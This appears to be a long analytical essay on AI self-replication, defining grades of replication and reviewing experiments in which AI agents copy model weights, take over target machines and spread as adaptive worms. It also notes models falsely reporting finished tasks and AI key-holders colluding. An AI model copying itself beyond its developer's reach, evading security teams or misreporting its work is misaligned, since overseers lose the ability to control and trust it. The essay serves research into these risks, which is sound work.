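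But suppose the company gives an AI agent the job of watching the traffic and starting more instances of itself. Stopping the agent would then stop the copying, so the company would have a digital self-replicator, although a simple one that follows instructions and is no cause for concern.

The test needs care outside a simulated world. If the chatbot broke down, its customers might leave, traffic would fall and the scaling software would start no more instances. Removing the chatbot would therefore stop the copying, but only because people had lost interest in it. An AI counts as copying itself only if the steps of the copying depend on what it does, and being popular isn't one of those steps.

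BobClaw passes because later copies inherit any edit Alice makes to its character file, and no copy appears if she shuts it down before it rents the server. But BobClaw does its thinking with a model rented from another company, and its files could never rebuild that model. Whether this is self-replication depends on whether one treats the rented model as part of the surroundings, as von Neumann treated his girders. It seems fair to do so, since biologists say that viruses replicate even though they rely on the machinery of the cells they infect. But the model is a very large part to take for granted, and by von Neumann's warning, a replicator that finds its intelligence ready-made hasn't solved much of the problem.

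A bacterium is an uncontroversial example of a replicator. It copies its DNA and follows the DNA's instructions to build the molecular machinery that does both jobs. It still needs sugar, minerals and warmth from its surroundings, and it would soon stop dividing in pure water. Nothing would count as a replicator if total independence were required. The bacterium differs from BobClaw in that its supplies are much simpler. It builds its own constructor from small molecules. AI at the industrial grade would have to do roughly the same, but its constructor would include mines, power stations and chip factories.

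### Where Self-Sustaining AI fits

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of Self-Sustaining AI covers indefinite operation, resources and self-defence, but not copying. An AI on a single server could meet the definition for a while by paying its bills and keeping intruders out. But servers wear out, so to operate indefinitely it would eventually have to move, which means starting a copy elsewhere and deleting the original. It could instead pay people to replace the server's parts one by one, but then a single fire could destroy it. In practice, a Self-Sustaining AI would need to be capable of digital self-replication, even if it never ran more than one copy at a time.

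A system that meets this definition also acquires its own resources, so it most closely matches the self-funded grade, as long as there are people to sell it computing. Without people, it would need the industrial grade to operate indefinitely. The definition doesn't specify whether people are around, so it covers two very different levels of ability.

None of the grades requires self-defence. Von Neumann's design cannot repair itself, as *From Idea to Reality* notes, and damage would easily stop it. A population of replicators can survive without repair or defence if new copies appear faster than old ones fail. Self-funded agents that each lasted only a few days could therefore persist for years as a population, although none of them would be Self-Sustaining. *Personality Self-Replicators* sensibly proposes testing survival and spread separately, by checking whether an agent can keep itself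 running for, say, a week and whether it goes on to make further copies.

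## Does the ability to do all work imply the ability to self-replicate?

Most of what a self-replicating AI would have to do is already somebody's job. Companies pay engineers to install AI models on new servers, and chip makers pay technicians to run the machines that etch the chips for those servers. This suggests a short argument that labour-automating AI must be able to replicate itself:

1. Every step in copying an AI and putting the copy to work is work that people now do for pay.
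2. Labour-automating AI can do all the work that people do for pay.
3. A system that can do every step of a process can carry out the whole process.
4. Therefore, labour-automating AI has the skill to replicate itself.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used the same reasoning to argue that AI could come to automate AI research. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over the tasks in AI research that people still do. Replication is a harder case because it is nobody's job, so the argument depends on dividing it into steps that people already do for other reasons.

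A self-replicating AI has to install itself, which is technically no different from an engineer installing other software, just as von Neumann's machine could build itself in the same way as any other machine. Once a labour-automating AI exists, its developer will also have to install it for customers. If people do that for pay, the AI can do it by definition. If an ordinary script does it, the AI only has to run the script.

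### Steps that are nobody's job

When everyone involved wants a copy of an AI to exist, each step of digital self-replication is work that people are paid to do. Suppose a bank wants a second installation of its AI in another city. A systems administrator prepares the servers, a network engineer copies the weights to them, and a machine-learning engineer loads the weights and starts inference. A tester then checks that the new installation does the same work as the first.

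The ability to do all work also implies the ability to self-replicate at the industrial grade. The chips, power stations and buildings that AI uses today all come from an economy that pays people to produce them, so making more is paid work almost by definition. Very long-run growth is more doubtful. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that an AI population that kept multiplying would exhaust one source of power or materials after another, and would eventually need science far beyond anything people have discovered. Research is a paid job, so labour-automating AI could do it at least as well as people do. That may not be good enough, but people would face the same uncertainty if they tried to grow that much.

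The ability to do all work does not necessarily include the ability to self-replicate when somebody is trying to prevent it. A developer may lock up the weights and employ a security team to look for unauthorised copies. No lawful job involves stealing an employer's product and then hiding from its security team for a year. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues) tested five leading models and found that they succeeded on many components of replication but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Keeping software running is a job, but passing an identity check isn't really work, since it depends on being a particular legal person.

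Security testing involves many of the remaining skills. Firms hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems, sometimes for months without the defenders knowing. Other people are paid to take malicious software apart or study how fraudsters operate. AI that could do all these jobs would have most of the skills of a thief. Criminals also pay one another for thefts, so "every job people do for pay" would literally include theft, but it would be odd to rest the argument on that technicality.

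However, a penetration tester has the client's permission and comes to no harm if the defenders notice something, whereas an unauthorised copy would have to stay hidden from people trying to delete it. An AI that is at least as good as people at this can still fail. Labour-automating AI can also do the defenders' work, and the developer would probably have far more computers to run it on than the unauthorised copy would.

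The claim that every step is paid work holds if nobody tries to stop the AI from copying itself. Otherwise, it supports only the weaker conclusion that the AI would be at least as good as the best security professionals at copying itself against opposition, and whether it succeeded would depend on the defenders.

### When no single system does everything

Labour-automating AI can do all paid work by definition, but several systems may share that work. Drexler's report describes such an arrangement, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in response to writers who pictured advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. People value AI for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single task requires every ability, so they could get everything they wanted from a large collection of services, each with limited tasks. Some services would coordinate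 others and some would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole would be as general as any AGI.

A translation service in such a world might be very capable in history, law and chemistry, because all of these help with translation, but it would not need to be able to set up a server. Neither would the services that drive lorries or read scans. An economy could therefore automate all its work even if hardly any of its AI systems could copy themselves.

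But installing AI services is work too, so some service in the collection, the installer, must be able to do it. If the installer can install every service, it can install another installer, which means that at least one member of the collection has the skill for digital self-replication. The new installer is only one part of the collection, but it could then install the translator, the lorry driver and everything else on the new machines, and the whole collection would have replicated. Similarly, a bacterium can replicate even though no single molecule in it copies the whole bacterium.

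A cautious designer could split the installer into a service that moves files, a service that allocates machines and a service that starts programs. None of these could copy itself alone, but together they could, because Drexler's collection also includes services to coordinate them. However, the collection might contain nothing that would start the process unprompted. Each service stops when it completes its task, and people decide what to request next. In his January 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this to the way large institutions give planning, decisions, execution and monitoring to separate groups. Institutions organized this way can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single agent controls the whole project.

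Dividing the work among specialists therefore leaves the skill intact and mainly affects the disposition, which it may not remove entirely. Drexler expects a collection of services to have a general tendency to acquire resources, as an economy does, and compares this to a tropism, the automatic response that makes a plant grow towards light. Suppose a forecasting service predicts more demand for translation, a purchasing service rents some servers and the installer puts copies of the translation service on them. If these three services respond in the same way to growing demand for forecasting, purchasing and installation, the collection will copy them too, even though none of its members has replication as a goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the broader possibility that a system made entirely of specialised tools could acquire the properties of an agent. The collection could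 also build a single, self-replicating agent if somebody asked for one, which Drexler lists among the dangers of CAIS.

AI specialists have since become less separate. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained once on very broad data and then adapted to many uses. The translator, the bookkeeper and the installer may now be one foundation model with three sets of instructions. If so, a single weights file contains the skills of all three, and copying the translator also copies most of the installer. AI is also starting to do the coordination. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes systems in which one model directs other, more specialised ones, so being a generalist is itself a specialised role.

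The argument still holds as long as its conclusion is about the collection of services. Evaluators who test each service separately could therefore find that none can copy itself and still miss the collection's ability to do so.

### From single steps to the whole sequence

As a general principle, it is false that whatever can do every step can do the whole. A bricklayer, a plumber and an electrician may all do good work and still produce a house with a wall where the pipes should go. Small errors also add up. If a process has N steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing every step correctly is

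p^N

This is why twenty steps at 95% each have a 36% chance of all succeeding. More reliable steps make longer processes possible, but the chance of success still shrinks with every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, it falls below half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it does so at 693. Getting a large model to run on unfamiliar machines might well take more than 69 steps, and building a chip factory takes far more than 693.

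In 2025 AI agents seemed to behave roughly like this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on software tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought this suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

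By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant risk in favour of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale, and κ describes how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. On a ten-hour task, it would have about a 0.1% chance of success if the risk were constant, but about a 6% chance if κ were 0.6. A person who also completed half of the one-hour tasks would have about a 20% chance.

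The curve could mean that agents get more reliable as they work, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that it could also arise if the risk were constant within each task and some tasks were riskier than others. The long tasks that agents complete might be the easy ones. Researchers need to run the same task many times to separate the two explanations.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the multiplication more directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave agents problems to fix in simulated business services, such as a nightly download that had failed because a login had expired. Agents attempted these subtasks singly and in chains of up to twenty. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the single subtasks, almost exactly the 95% in the example. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the chains of twenty, but it completed 72.7%.

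Some of this difference comes from the grading, because an agent could pass a chain without passing every check along the way. Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects real competence. A model that copes with the early parts of a simulated business usually copes with the later parts too, so its failures cluster in a few difficult places. Success over twenty steps in the same setting therefore depends less on twenty independent chances than on whether the agent understands the setting. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or very badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

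After Wan and colleagues set aside chains that might have been unfairly graded, in 77% of the failed runs on chains of twenty the agent had done the underlying work correctly and got only the final answer wrong. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated businesses, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. But this kind of mistake would matter much less in replication than in office work, because if an AI gets a copy running and then reports on it inaccurately, the copy still runs.

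### Recovering from errors

Whether an agent can complete a long process depends heavily on how well it recovers from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model with three probabilities per step. An agent with no uncorrected error makes one with probability q. If there is an uncorrected error, either the agent fixes it, with probability r, or the error ruins the run, with probability b. Suppose that q is 3% and b is 5%. An agent that never fixes its errors has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without ruining the run. An agent with a 50% chance of fixing an error at each step has about a 77% chance, even though q is the same for both agents.

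Today's agents often lack this ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from their first mistake. But an AI with this weakness could not be labour-automating. Building firms pay site managers to notice a misplaced wall and get it moved, and software firms pay engineers to work out why a server has stopped responding. Labour-automating AI can do these jobs for months without supervision, so it can recover from errors at least as well as the people who now do them. It can also manage the whole sequence, because that is a job too.

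The third premise therefore still holds, but only for AI that can do whole jobs. An AI that could do every separate task in a data centre but couldn't manage the data centre might fail to replicate itself, for the same reason it would fail as an employee.

Systems can also correct errors by repeating steps, even if the underlying model is mediocre. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate agent call for each move and collected answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go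 to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

In the earlier example, where p is 95%, a lead of two votes makes each step 99.7% reliable, which raises the chance of completing all twenty steps correctly from 36% to about 95%. A lead of three votes raises that chance to 99.7%.

Real work is rarely like the puzzle, where the moves were small, the rules for choosing them were known in advance, and most errors were accidental slips. Voting doesn't correct a shared misconception, so if every copy of a model is wrong about how a certain server works, they will agree on the wrong answer. Dividing an unfamiliar project into small steps also takes judgement, and is again part of a manager's job.

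Replication is also more forgiving than most work because it may need to succeed only once. An AI that completes the process 36% of the time has about an 89% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models and found that they succeeded at least once in five attempts on between 85% and 92% of tasks, but the share of tasks on which they succeeded every time ranged from 42% to 86%. One success in five attempts would be unacceptable in a job such as payroll, but an AI with that record at copying itself could still multiply, unless a failed attempt set it back badly, for example by alerting a security team.

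### A company whose AI staff hold no keys

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the AI has the skill to replicate itself. Replication also requires access, resources and a disposition to replicate, and doing every job in a company does not guarantee any of these.

In a hypothetical haulage company, AI does all the work. It drives the lorries, plans the routes, keeps the accounts, repairs the forklifts and maintains the company's servers. The company rents this AI from a developer, which keeps the weights in its own data centres. The owner opens a depot in another city and tells the AI systems administrator to copy itself onto the depot's server, so that the depot can keep working if its internet connection fails.

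The administrator has the password to every machine the company owns and knows how to install a model. It could easily open another session with the developer's service, pass on its instructions and notes, and have a second administrator working for the depot within minutes. But that would be personality self-replication, and the new administrator would stop working when the connection ended. The AI can't install its own weights at the depot because it can't read them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) met the same limitation when they tested commercial models for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, so they measured whether the models could copy another model's weights. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81% of runs.

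The administrator could instead install a model with public weights, but that would be a different AI and might be bad at planning routes. It could try to take its own weights from the developer, but the developer's security staff would then oppose it. It could also build a new AI. AI research is paid work, so labour-automating AI can do it, and could in principle train a model as capable as itself without seeing its own weights. This would take more money and chips than any haulage company has, and the new model would be an equal rather than a copy. Still, an AI with enough resources could do it, so securing the weights is not an absolute barrier.

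Now suppose the company is the developer itself, and AI does every job there too. Keeping the keys away from the AI staff is harder here, because one of the jobs is to install the weights on new servers. The company could reserve that job for a person, but the AI would still be able to do it.

Alternatively, the company could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decode them. The AI staff could ask for new instances to start on those chips but could never read the weights. They could still multiply within the company's data centres, which is digital self-replication, but the company could end it by switching off the approved chips. An AI may therefore be able to make thousands of copies of itself without having the access it needs to make one beyond its developer's reach.

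The company could also divide the keys among its AI staff, as a bank might give two clerks different halves of a vault combination. Drexler thinks collusion among AI systems would be fragile if they were numerous and diverse, with different histories and roles, and he lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. If the AI systems holding the keys are instances of one foundation model, an error or malicious instruction that affects one may well affect the others, so dividing the keys would protect the company less than it would with human staff.

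The AI may also lack the resources to replicate itself. If the developer gave the haulage company a copy of the weights, the depot's server might be too small to run them, and the AI accountant might have no authority to buy a bigger one. The copying also would not have begun without the owner's instruction.

### The conclusion at each grade

At the digital grade, the argument supports the conclusion that labour-automating AI could copy itself about as reliably as a good team of engineers could, if people gave it its own weights, a computer that could run them and an instruction to do so. This follows almost directly from the definition of labour-automating AI, which covers that team's work. It would be hard to explain why an AI that could do every other job failed at this one, unless the test was unfair or examined only one of a collection of AI systems.

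The argument is weaker for the self-funded grade of self-replication. AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as people can do work worth paying for, and it could spend the earnings on servers. But besides skill, it needs customers who are willing to hire it and, usually, somebody to hold the bank account.

At the industrial grade, AI that could do all human work would have every skill people now use to produce chips, power and robots, because that work includes physical jobs. It would not necessarily have the factories or enough robots to run them, so Cotra distinguishes AI that could be self-sufficient from AI that already is. AI that could do only computer work might still become self-sufficient with human help. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that AI which beat every expert at remote computer work could direct human labourers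 to build robots for it. It might then take a year or two before AI and robots did all the work of making more AI, and the AI would still need people until then.

The definition also requires more than industrial self-replication does. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation for an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing something if all the people leave. At "parity", losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. AI that did every job at least as well and as cheaply as people would be well past parity, since the people's work would no longer be needed. But an AI industry only needs to be adequate to copy itself, as long as it makes new chips and robots faster than the old ones wear out. It could be slow, wasteful and much worse than people at most of the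 work.

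## Self-replication without the ability to do all work

Computer worms show that digital self-replication doesn't imply the ability to do all human work. Worms are simple programs, but researchers have also tested AI agents on replication since 2023, and the results suggest that an AI able to copy itself need not be capable of most other things.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It copied itself to other computers without human help, and each copy did the same. It is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 machines, but that figure apparently began as a guess that it had reached a tenth of the 60,000 computers then online. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, thought it had infected only a couple of thousand.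 Regional networks still disconnected from the internet's backbone for several days to prevent reinfection.

The worm could do nothing except spread, and it did even that badly. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by making them report that they already had the worm, so he programmed it to copy itself 14% of the time whatever a machine reported. Many machines ended up running several copies at once and became too slow to use. A person doing the same job would have seen the problem and stopped, but the worm had no way to detect it.

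The worm still met every condition for digital self-replication except being an AI. Because it took over the machines it ran on, it also met the standard for the self-funded grade without earning any money. Worms did not need the lax security of the early internet to spread. In July 2001, Code Red reached 359,000 computers within a week of its release.

The Morris worm was limited by its fixed program. It ran on only two kinds of computer, and it became harmless once administrators had dealt with the few weaknesses it relied on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have been able to stop worms in general this way, because each worm carries a set of methods that its author chose in advance. An AI agent could examine each new machine, choose an approach to suit it, and try something else if that failed, so fixing one weakness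 would block only one approach. However, the agent needs a model that may take up a hundred gigabytes, which it has to bring with it or find at its destination.

A self-replicating language model could in principle have as narrow a range of abilities as a computer worm. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on tiny models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, that are meant to reproduce without copying a weights file. The parent has to write the code that defines its offspring, the training code, and the training data. In the simplest case, the offspring learns only to repeat this process. If the parent had other abilities, the offspring would have to learn those too in order to match it, so each additional ability makes replication by this method harder. Additional abilities don't make copying a weights file harder, except that more capable models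 tend to have larger files.

### METR's pilot in 2023

The AI agents that people use are general-purpose models, and in 2023 they were far from being able to replicate themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a pilot study by METR, then called ARC Evals, of what it termed autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI with this ability could make money, use it to obtain computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change its strategy when one failed. The researchers did not require it to steal its own weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked.

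The team built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each could run commands on a virtual machine, and most tasks came with any account details the agent needed. The team considered all twelve tasks easier than replicating in the real world. They ranged from finding a password in a file to modifying an open model so that it could handle longer texts. The task closest to replication was installing GPT-J, a small open model, on a rented server. A person judged whether the agent completed, partly completed or failed each task.

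The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all of them on the four easiest tasks, such as making a phone call through an online service or looking up a fact on Wikipedia. None of them got GPT-J running, though one rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code. The agents often had sensible plans but couldn't overcome the difficulties they met, and one of them ended more than half of its failed tasks repeating the same actions in a loop. When the Claude agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash, it decided to test its solution by stopping the scaffold, which would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

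The team designed the pilot to measure agents' skill regardless of their willingness to do the tasks. When an agent refused a task, a team member replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and the agent continued. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results couldn't rule out replication by the next generation of models, especially with better scaffolds or further training.

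### The first complete copies

The next generation of open models could do the installation. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models in the same scaffold. The team mainly chose models with public weights, so that the copies wouldn't depend on a developer's servers.

Each system had access to its own weights and code, and a passkey for a second container (a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine) with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The team told the system to replicate itself there but gave it no list of steps. They had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of what to install, so the system had to work out what was missing. The files it had to copy did include a script for starting the model. Each system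 had ten attempts, with a time limit of 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones. An attempt succeeded if the model and its scaffold were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, which used a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, each succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A Qwen model with 14 billion, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that succeeds in seven of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A greeting is also a weak test of whether a copy can do everything the original could, but this probably matters little here because the copy had the same weights and code.

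The results are strong evidence that an AI doesn't need exceptional general ability to copy itself in these conditions. The successful models ranked well below the leading commercial models of the time on public scoreboards. General ability still helped. The only models that succeeded averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models, and the correlation between LiveBench scores and success rates was 0.69. Differences in general ability would account for about half of the variation in success rates (0.69² is 0.48). The rest could come from chance, since each system had only ten attempts, or from more specific strengths and weaknesses.

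*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a forum post about an earlier paper by the same team, notes that the researchers didn't technically meet METR's threshold, even though their system copied its weights and scaffold and adapted to errors. That threshold includes making money and obtaining computing power. In the later experiment, too, the second container was available to any system that presented the passkey. The Fudan results are a good example of digital self-replication, but they don't show whether these systems could have found or paid for a computer.

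### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench* covers more of what an AI would need outside a laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the benchmark's four skills into 20 task families containing 86 tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest version of nine.

These scores are easy to misread, because they measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

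1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 50% when p is 6.7%, so a model could score 50% on a task that it failed 14 times out of 15.

Models were good at renting servers of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They had trouble with identity checks, making lasting copies, and the more realistic protections around weights. AISI expected the identity check to become easier as image generators improved. Some of the low scores may reflect reluctance more than inability, because models sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, or noticed that their surroundings were simulated and declined to continue.

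AISI designed the benchmark to test skills that it considers necessary for replication. A model that can't do some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, which helps a developer argue that the model is safe. Success on every task would not prove that a model can replicate, as AISI acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The model would still have to do the tasks in sequence, against real services, without anyone stopping it.

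The same caution applies to the best-known trend in this area. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success on 11 of the 20 RepliBench replication evaluations rose from below 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. This doesn't mean that those two models had a 60% chance of replicating. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. If a model succeeded 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at two others, it would average 60%, but its chance of completing all four would be about 7% if the stages were independent.

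### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of the whole sequence. Air and colleagues gave each agent a single instruction to take control of another machine, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copied model. The agents had ordinary command-line tools and no human help during the run. A run succeeded if the model on the second machine answered requests.

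The success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% over nine months of releases. The number of runs that reached each stage shows that most of the improvement was in the stages after the agent gained control of the target.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
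| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copied model answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 could generally move them but had trouble getting the copied model to work. So the later models had improved mainly at transferring large files and setting up AI software, which engineers are paid to do. Skill at one kind of work can make a model much better at replicating itself, even if it remains poor at many other jobs.

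These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of its 40 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate to 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so the same change would lower its rate from 33% to 15%. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring whether a model has the skill, but the resulting rates are little help in predicting how a model would behave if somebody asked it to replicate.

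The clearest cases of self-replication in the experiment are the open models that copied themselves, because the Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model's weights instead of their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, ran on a single graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), the same rate as GPT-5.4. A larger but older Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in only 19% of its runs.

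Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one instruction. The model copied itself to the second machine, the copy there copied itself to the third, and that one copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the start. Each target had a different weakness, so the copies couldn't simply repeat what had worked before.

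One successful chain shows that copies can keep the ability to replicate, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they do. In separate experiments with the larger Qwen model, Air and colleagues measured success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at successive steps. If each copy had only one attempt, three steps in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries, but copies that could keep trying would do much better. The later copies still gained control of their targets in over 90% of runs, so most of the failures again came in copying and set-up.

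### What made the targets easy

Palisade's experiment favoured the agents in several ways, most of which Air and colleagues acknowledge. They gave each target one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. The instruction named the target, so the agent didn't have to find a suitable machine, and every target had enough graphics processors and disk space to run the model. For the open models, the agent handed the copying to a second agent to avoid running out of working memory halfway through. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

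Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who wasn't involved in the study, made a similar criticism to *The Guardian*, as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also noted that malware has copied itself for decades. Skilled attackers try to go unnoticed, he argued, but a worm that sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network each time it reached a new machine would be very conspicuous.

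Air and colleagues agree that large transfers are detectable in principle, but point out that companies that work with AI routinely move large models. The copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for businesses to detect an intrusion. That median comes from attacks by people, who may have tried harder to hide, so it could overstate how long an AI that didn't try to hide would go undetected.

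O'Reilly's criticism is serious if the experiment is meant to predict how far such an AI would spread. It matters much less to whether an AI must be able to do all human work before it can copy itself, because the open models did install working copies of themselves on another computer, even though it was an easy target. The criticism does limit that conclusion to settings where no one seriously tries to stop the AI. If defenders become good enough, an AI might need skills across many fields to get past them, and the experiment can't show how many.

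### Results since May 2026

A month later, Guan and colleagues reported a test on a larger and more varied network. They built an AI-driven worm around an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, which included servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given every machine a type of weakness common in real companies. In 15 separate runs of seven days each, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

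It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after the model's training ended. The Morris worm could not have done this, because everything it could do was already in its code.

However, many of the copies depended on others. Machines with a suitable graphics processor ran their own copy of the model, and weaker machines sent requests to them. Only the copies with their own model meet the definition of digital self-replication. The rest are closer to personality self-replication, except that they used a model the worm had installed instead of a company's. No company could have cut them off by closing an account, but defenders could have disabled a whole group by finding and shutting down the machine that served it.

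The model also had a lot of help from its scaffold. Guan and colleagues write that small models tend to lose track of what they have tried, write faulty code and lack specialised knowledge. Their scaffold divided the work into phases, stored discoveries and supplied relevant information when the model needed it. With this help, a model that was an obviously weak worker spread across most of the network. But people wrote the scaffold for this one purpose, so the result doesn't show that the model could have worked out how to spread without it.

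In experiments that Anthropic published in October, GLM-5.2 had to spread model software across eight simulated Android devices, with some of the usual security steps removed. Tom's Hardware reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Small models did better at a narrower task, in which Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

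Differences between the two set-ups probably explain much of this. Guan and colleagues gave their model a scaffold built for spreading, and some of their machines had graphics processors. Anthropic was interested in much cheaper devices, such as television boxes and, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, smart ovens. GLM-5.2 could organise the copying but was too big to run on these devices. More general ability can therefore make digital self-replication harder as well as easier. It helps a model deal with an unfamiliar machine, but it usually requires a larger model, which can run on fewer of the machines it reaches.

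### Replication scores beside work scores

In the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score on RepliBench. It could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, at least when given ten attempts, but it was still a very limited worker. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reliably complete only tasks that would take a person up to a few minutes. On tasks of about an hour, it succeeded half the time. A model this unreliable could not have run a company or even filled one job at a company.

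AISI reports that, over similar periods, the best scores on its replication tests rose from below 5% to above 60%, and success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In Palisade's later tests, Opus 4.6 could usually install a working model on a machine it had just taken over. Those tests took place while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was rising from 2.5% to 15.8%, so the best agents still failed at more than four out of five freelance projects.

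No AI system of late 2026 can do every paid job, so any that can replicate can do so without that ability. The Fudan team's successful systems and Qwen3.6-27B made working copies of themselves on other machines, or on containers that stood in for other machines. The counterexample holds without the work scores, but the scores show that these systems were far from being able to do every paid job. Even the best models of the time were far from it, and a model with 14 billion parameters was nowhere near the best.

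The percentages don't measure how much easier replication is than work, because the people who write a test decide how difficult it is. The Fudan team gave its systems a passkey, and the best of them succeeded 70% of the time. Palisade's newer Qwen model had to gain control of the target first, and it succeeded 33% of the time. The lower rate doesn't mean that replication had become harder between the two experiments. Palisade could probably have brought every score close to zero by adding good defences. Scores on the Remote Labor Index would likewise be much higher if its clients wanted simpler things. Rates of 81% on one test and 15.8% on another therefore don't mean that AI is five times closer to replicating than to doing freelance work.

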